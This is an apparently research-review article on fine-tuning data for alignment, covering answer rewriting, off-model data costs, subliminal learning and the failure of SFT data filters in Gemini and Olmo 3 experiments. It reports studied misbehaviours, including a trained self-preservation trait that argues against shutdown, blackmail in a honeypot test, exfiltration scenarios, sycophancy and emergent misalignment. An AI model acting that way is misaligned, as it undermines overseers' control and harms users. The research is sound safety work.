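Selection is limited to the answers the model has sampled. If only one answer in a thousand explains its refusal as well as the developers would like, a pipeline needs about 700 candidates for an even chance of finding one, and the scorer has to recognize it. A rewriter can start from an ordinary answer and add the missing explanation in one pass.

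Meta revised coding answers that had failed its judge, whereas Anthropic revised answers that had already passed its filter. Improving these passing answers still made a large difference. A pass-or-fail check can't identify which of them need improvement, because it treats barely acceptable and excellent answers alike.

But the experiments don't establish that rewriting beats every form of selection. The judge only checked whether the model took the misaligned action that the scenario invited, and the preference model was a poor guide in these scenarios. A judge given the relevant section of the constitution could have graded the reasoning in several candidates and kept the best. Kutasov and colleagues didn't report a comparison between that method and rewriting. It would be a fair test if both used the same amount of computation.

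Rewriting also requires a model that can improve the draft. Sonnet 4 could write a more thoughtful answer once it had a draft and a written standard to compare it with. A model that can't solve a math problem may not be able to fix its own solution, even after repeated reviews.

Rewritten documents may still need filtering. Anthropic also trains Claude on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and stories, that reflect the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude rewrites each document, and a scoring step then removes those that still don't fit.

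### Do the reasons matter?

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tests Anthropic's explanation on a small scale. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as choosing gifts. The model boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training solution began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

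This supports the idea that stating a general rule helps a model apply it more widely. But a neutral opening sentence saying only that the question was one of a larger set of problems raised the figure to 62.5%. The researchers can't explain why. Some of the benefit of added reasoning may therefore come from something other than its content.

They also trained models on two versions of advice about animals. Both versions made the same recommendations, but one gave reasons based on animal welfare and the other gave practical reasons such as cost or cleanliness. For example, both recommended moving a harmless spider outside, one because the spider may be able to suffer and the other to avoid a mess. The model trained on the welfare version expressed more concern for animals on new prompts. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the test measured expressed concern and only the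 welfare version contained much of it.

### What another model's rewrites can cost

Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the difficult-advice answers for its own training, so the data were on-model. Many developers would instead use a stronger model as the rewriter, and de la Fuente and Conmy found that this can damage the model being trained (the student).

The researchers used SFT to give Qwen3.5-4B either concern for animal welfare or a self-preservation trait, which makes the model argue against its own shutdown. GPT-4.1 wrote the first answers for both traits. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student model rewrote them to make the reasons behind the trait more explicit. The researchers measured side effects with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

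In a follow-up with two more rewriters, the student scored between 72.7% and 74.2% before training. Training on its own rewrites lowered its score to 67.2% with the animal-welfare data and 68.9% with the self-preservation data. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it at least twice as much, to between 57.1% and 60.4%.

Across the rewriters, science accuracy fell more when the student assigned lower probability to the rewritten text. This is a correlation, since the rewriters differed in other ways too. The rewriter's ability doesn't explain the drop, because rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, preserved science accuracy about as well as the student's own rewrites did.

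However, on-model rewrites taught both traits less strongly than GPT-4.1's rewrites did. This was also true of the larger Qwen model for animal welfare, where its rewrites led to an average score of 1.65 out of 5, compared with 2.03 for GPT-4.1's. Rewrites from a different model change the student more, in both good and bad ways, and may also teach it unintended habits.

Research on forgetting offers a possible reason. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model forgets in fine-tuning depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task. Training on text that the student would rarely write moves it further from the original model. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (Prasanna, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests more specifically that such text forces the model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly.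 The paper found that a little training on unrelated data to restore the old style recovered most of the lost performance.

### Mixing in the student's ordinary answers

De la Fuente and Conmy turned that last finding into a method and tested it on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The training set had 9,963 answers by Claude Opus that apply a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to act in its own interest. They tested how well this worked in two simulated scenarios, one on murder and one on exfiltration (secretly copying material out of a system). They then added 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions, about 23% of the combined set. The table compares this with other ways of using or replacing the Opus answers. The last column is the average rate of misbehaviour in the two scenarios.

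| Training data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Opus answers, ignoring the 5% of tokens least likely under Qwen | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen's own answers applying the philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Opus answers mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 69% | 4% |
| Opus answers first, Qwen's ordinary answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

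Training on the Opus answers alone nearly eliminated the misbehaviour but lowered the score on the science questions by 22 points. Mixing in Qwen's ordinary answers restored almost all of those points and kept misbehaviour low. When the ordinary answers came after the Opus answers instead of being mixed in, the science score recovered but the misbehaviour returned. The researchers didn't run all these tests together, so small differences between rows mean little.

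Ignoring the least likely 5% of tokens amounts to filtering within an answer. It recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without removing any examples. A filter on whole answers can't remove unusual wording without rejecting the entire answer.

The student had to write the ordinary answers itself. Training on Claude Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 prompts gave a science score of 38.9%, compared with 71.7% for training on Qwen's answers. This comparison used one training run for each source.

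Some of the lost accuracy came from questions that the trained model never finished answering. In one run, it gave a final answer to about 71% of the science questions, compared with 98% before training. It was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

The evidence for these losses comes mostly from one benchmark. The animal-welfare models showed no clear difference between on-model and off-model rewrites on a general-knowledge test, and a similar loss for both on a mathematics test. Kutasov and colleagues don't report science scores for their experimental models, so it is unclear how Claude's rewrites of its own answers affect science performance.

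### When better data are not enough

SFT itself can also limit how much better answers help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that fix faults in small models. One fault was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

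To find out whether the data or the training method mattered more, the researchers ran the search four times with different restrictions. In the first, the agents could only choose and combine public data for SFT. In the second, they could also build examples from templates or from the model's own answers. The third added a term that pulls the model's token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself. The fourth allowed any training method. The agents could never use answers written by themselves or by a larger model.

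The table shows how much the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall figure is a geometric mean across several tests, so one poor result lowers it sharply. The feedback test is part of a sycophancy benchmark, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback test | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on selected public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
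| SFT on freely built data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT with the extra term, freely built data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any training method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Choosing or building better data for plain SFT achieved less than a quarter of what the unrestricted search did. The agents tried at least 150 methods in each search, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. But each condition was run only once, so the gap between 6.0% and 4.5% is too small to interpret. The researchers also didn't check these results on a test the agents hadn't been optimizing for.

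The overall figures understate how well SFT did on some tasks. On the feedback test, selected public data closed about 60% as much of the gap as the best unrestricted method. But it did almost nothing on ELEPHANT, and the geometric mean weights that failure heavily.

The unrestricted winner changed the internal activations of a copy of the model to make the copy less sycophantic, then trained the original model to match the copy's token probabilities. Like rewriting, this gave the model a better target than its own ordinary output. The rules of the second search allowed only the 2-billion-parameter model itself as the rewriter, so we can't conclude much from the result about what a capable rewriter could have achieved.

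In a second experiment by the same group, training data alone worked much better. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 solely by creating training data. In about 60 hours, it produced a set of roughly 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Training on this set raised the model's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some supervised alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Even so, the poor results for SFT on the 2-billion-parameter model may not apply to stronger models.

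## Removing a behaviour by filtering: experiments on Gemini and Olmo 3

Developers often notice an unwanted behaviour only after they have trained a model. They can try to fix it by finding and removing the training examples that show or encourage the behaviour, then training the model again. Two groups tested this in 2026, one on Gemini and the other on Olmo 3, and most of the behaviours remained after retraining.

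Filtering removes a behaviour only if a small part of the data causes it. If any 1,000 of 25,000 examples are enough to teach the behaviour, removing the 2,500 most suspicious leaves 22,500, and the retrained model learns it anyway. Filtering also fails if the model learned the behaviour before SFT.

### Tracing Gemini's behaviour to SFT

SFT data are a sensible place to look for the source of a behaviour in Gemini. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training, trained them on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks.

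The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pre-training. One reader also suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning may have done little for safety. If so, the result wouldn't apply to models with stronger safety training.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, after finding that filters on SFT data often failed to remove unwanted traits. It examined three behaviours:

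- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a judge counts the answers that express doubt.
- **Blackmail:** the model threatens someone in a modified version of Anthropic's honeypot test.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress or frustration when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A judge rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

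Gemini 3 Flash showed all three behaviours after SFT on Gemini's data, while Olmo 3 did not after SFT on its own. Olmo's good result on blackmail is weak evidence that it avoids blackmail, because it almost never noticed that blackmail was possible.

### Same prompts, different answers

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and built four training sets that differed only in the answers. One kept Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, respectively. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Because the prompts and base model were the same each time, any large difference between the trained models had to come from the answers.

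Date confusion and blackmail persisted with the Gemini answers but not with the Olmo answers. The sets from Kimi and GLM supported the same conclusion, so the result wasn't specific to Olmo's data. The model trained on the Olmo answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to use blackmail when it did notice, so noticing less often doesn't fully explain its lower blackmail rate.

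Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. Pre-training may also contribute, because Gemini's base model still expressed more negative emotion than Olmo's after both had trained on Olmo data.

The researchers also mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce blackmail.

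### Replacing answers and dropping prompts

Next, the researchers looked for small groups of prompts that mattered more than the rest. A judge picked out 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which either answer involved role-play. They then replaced the answers to these prompts or dropped the prompts. The table shows the pattern for date confusion with the date prompts. The pattern was the same for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

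| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Gemini answers | Present |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Olmo answers | Olmo answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | Absent |
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |

The second row is the result of an ordinary filter, which removes the prompts most closely related to the behaviour. The behaviour remains after this filtering, but replacing the answers to the same prompts, which make up only 5% to 7% of the data, removes the behaviour.

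The date filter selected every prompt with an answer that mentioned a date, whether or not the answer expressed doubt. A judge overlooking a few obvious examples is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts gives the model other answers to learn from, which presumably treat dates normally. Dropping the prompts only removes Gemini's answers, so the model's handling of dates depends on what it learns from the rest of the data. The model is probably not just returning to a habit from pre-training, because date confusion didn't appear when the date prompts were missing and all the other answers came from Olmo's data. Those other answers seem to determine how the model handles dates by default, even though they don't mention dates.

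Google DeepMind attributes the blackmail to Gemini's strong tendency to role-play, which a model trained on its answers picks up and applies to the blackmail scenario. The evidence for one specific source is weaker for blackmail than for date confusion, because nearly every change to the data affected blackmail. The researchers also tested groups of prompts with refusals and with answers that mentioned a possible simulation. When they used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that had led to refusals, less than 1% of the set, blackmail increased. Date confusion changed about as much as the number of replaced answers would predict, except when the researchers targeted dates.

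These are preliminary results from an informal report. The researchers guessed which groups of prompts to try, and they tested replacement on Olmo's prompts, not on the much larger mixture that Google uses for Gemini. Replacing answers also carries the usual risks of off-model data.

### What could make a filter fail

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations. Two of them involve personas, the characters that a model can play. On this view, SFT makes the model more like the kind of assistant that would have written the training answers, including in situations that the answers don't cover.

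| Explanation | Why filtering would fail | Fit with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak forms of the behaviour | Plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry the trait | Poor |
| Persona learned in pre-training | SFT data bring out a "Gemini" character that already has the trait | Poor in its simplest form, since the three behaviours responded differently |
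| Persona learned from the answers | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait | Plausible |
| Gaps in the prompts | No example covers the situation, so the model falls back on pre-training | Poor for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause the trait even with good answers | Poor for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
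| Fixed in pre-training | No SFT data could remove the trait | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

The remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are mild examples and a persona learned from the answers. Under either explanation, the behaviour should grow gradually as the share of Gemini answers rises and persist after the clearest examples are removed. Developers could find mild examples with a more sensitive judge, but if the trait is part of a persona, there may be no particular set of examples to find.

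### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. A trait passes from one model to another through data that have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a model (the teacher) that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
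3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. Researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The preference can still transfer even though the filter in step 3 removes everything it is meant to remove. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. In this model, that direction affects both which numbers it writes and which animal it prefers. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference almost stopped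 transferring. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers wouldn't normally produce the same preference.

Some of the signal may be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training answers with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher had started an answer with each number. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter on single answers can't detect these frequencies, just as it can't detect Llama 3's overused apologies.

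The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines the size of that set. When the teacher model favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect also weakened when they changed the system prompt between training and testing, and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA.

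### Why the Gemini result is a poor fit

Google DeepMind's main argument against subliminal learning is that the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different random weights. The original work found the effect mainly between models that started from the same weights.

This argument is weaker than it was in June, because in October 2026 Tang and colleagues reported transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. But when the student trained on sampled numbers, transfer was usually much weaker across models than within the same model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% did, with a median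 gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer across models.

The test with dates is better evidence, and it clearly shows that the subject of the answers mattered. Replacing Gemini's answers on the date prompts, which made up 7% of its answers, removed the behaviour, and using Gemini's answers on those prompts alone produced it. If all of Gemini's answers carried date confusion equally, replacing 7% of them should have made little difference.

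The students also doubted the date less often than their teachers did, but resorted to blackmail more often. Google DeepMind takes this as a further sign that the process was more complicated than direct transfer.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) describes an experiment on ordinary questions that comes closer to the Gemini result. Tang and Yen trained two versions of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, on 22 scenarios. One learned to accept risks of harm to people for the sake of its task, and the other learned to avoid them. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

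Students trained on these answers still picked up the teachers' attitudes to risk. In a test where an agent must choose between its goal and human safety, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For Granite-4.1-8B, a model from a different developer, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers based on a Mistral model.

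A correctness filter can't remove this effect, because every answer was correct. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove it either. Excluding from training the tokens at which the two teachers would have made different choices, about 2% of the total, cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10 and the gap between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. Excluding the same number of random tokens didn't reduce either gap.

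Tang and Yen found these tokens by comparing two teachers they had deliberately made different. A developer with only one teacher would need a suitable second model for comparison. Even with the two teachers, removing the tokens left a significant difference between the students.

### Filtering Olmo 3's data

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested filtering on a wider range of behaviours. They started with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it was just before SFT and trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that appeared to become more common after SFT:

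- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, using four methods. In the first, Gemini 3 Flash acted as a judge and scored every example. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of the behaviour in the model's activations. The third compared how SFT changed the activations on each example with how it changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was EK-FAC, which uses training gradients to estimate each example's influence on the model's answers.

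For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and asked it 100 questions about the behaviour. To control for the smaller training set, they compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, except for refusal. The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples didn't make the model validate feelings any less. It would help to know how many of those 50 were among the 2,500.

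In one run, a filter appeared to succeed because SFT had barely worked. Removing the examples that the probe had ranked highest for ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the original on every other behaviour, so the filter hadn't targeted that behaviour specifically.

Rosser and Lee then trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including presenting both sides and leaning liberal. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal didn't increase. Refusal came back when they mixed the coding data with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal.

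Refusal is easier to filter because the model learns it only from a recognizable group of examples. The model can learn the other behaviours without such a group. Rosser and Lee think that many of them appear together when SFT makes the model act more consistently like an assistant.

### A test with known bad examples

A filter can fail because it picks the wrong examples, so Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a mixture in which they knew which examples should be removed. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

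| Method | Bad examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge found 97.3% of the bad examples. The model trained with the 163 it missed gave no misaligned answers out of 800, though a true rate of up to about 0.4% is still possible. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation comparison but left twice as much misalignment, so either some bad examples mattered more than others or the harmless examples that remained had different effects.

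This shows that the judge and the probe can find harmful data, but the task was much easier than the main experiment. Half of the examples were bad, they all came from one source on one subject, and each method removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. Most importantly, the remaining half didn't cause misalignment, whereas in the main experiment even coding problems brought out most of the behaviours.

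### Objections to the Olmo result

The strongest challenge is that filtering only the SFT data can't remove a behaviour the model learned earlier, in mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training stage uses about 100 billion tokens and concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and written reasoning. Some of that data comes from the same source as the SFT data.

Rosser and Lee found good evidence that this had happened. When they made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," it behaved more like the fine-tuned one, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. They also cut off answers from the fully trained Olmo 3 just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. Most of the behaviours were already present. Only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new in SFT. Filtering still failed to remove validating feelings, so earlier learning can't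 be the whole explanation.

To get around the problem, Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment for two behaviours on a version of Olmo 3 that had not been through mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. Models that showed less of a behaviour were also often worse assistants overall, so even this improvement is hard to interpret.

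Another objection is that the training run was small. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant-style answer 14.5% of the time, the researchers' fine-tuned version 49% of the time, and the published Olmo 3 reasoning model 98% of the time. A full run might teach behaviours that this short one only brought out. It would also contain about a hundred times as many examples, which could give the model even more ways to learn the same behaviour. Training with LoRA may also have affected the result, because its settings matter a lot in subliminal learning.

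The judge's instructions may not have suited every behaviour. In the published prompt, the judge had to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. Those signs may help find misaligned advice, but they are an odd way to find examples that validate feelings. The other three methods didn't use these instructions and did no better, so a better prompt might not have changed the overall result.

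The bold-text test is the least secure. Rosser and Lee report that they removed the bold markers from the training data and that the retrained model used bold just as often. A commenter who ran a quick, informal replication with Claude's help found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it, and wrote that the original test had changed only the coding data. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of answers before SFT, compared with 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions were different. The replication could contain errors, but until someone repeats the test with shared code, the original result is weak evidence that editing the data doesn't work.

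### When filtering removes a behaviour

Filtering has a good chance of working when a behaviour comes from a distinct group of examples, the model didn't have it before SFT, and the rest of the data don't encourage it. Risky financial advice met all three conditions, and refusal in Olmo 3 came close. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that removing small sets of influential examples reliably reduced misalignment, both in artificial tests of emergent misalignment and in one real post-training dataset. Filtering is therefore still a reasonable response to a contaminated source or a batch of bad answers.

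Filtering is much less likely to work for general habits of style or character, because so many examples can support them. The problem also occurs outside SFT. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes using text patterns to remove examples of a behaviour from preference data, but preference training still tended to strengthen the behaviour. The study suggests that related examples left in the data may have been enough to cause this.

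Before building an elaborate filter, developers can train a small model on an unrelated part of the data, such as coding problems, and test it for the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, removing the most obvious examples from the full set probably won't help. Otherwise, filtering is worth trying, though it may still fail, as it did for the behaviour of validating feelings.

The Gemini experiments suggest that when filtering fails, developers should keep the relevant prompts and get better answers to them, from a different model if necessary. They should compare this with dropping those prompts and with dropping an equal number at random. They should also check that the retrained model is still a competent assistant, because a failed training run can also make the behaviour disappear.
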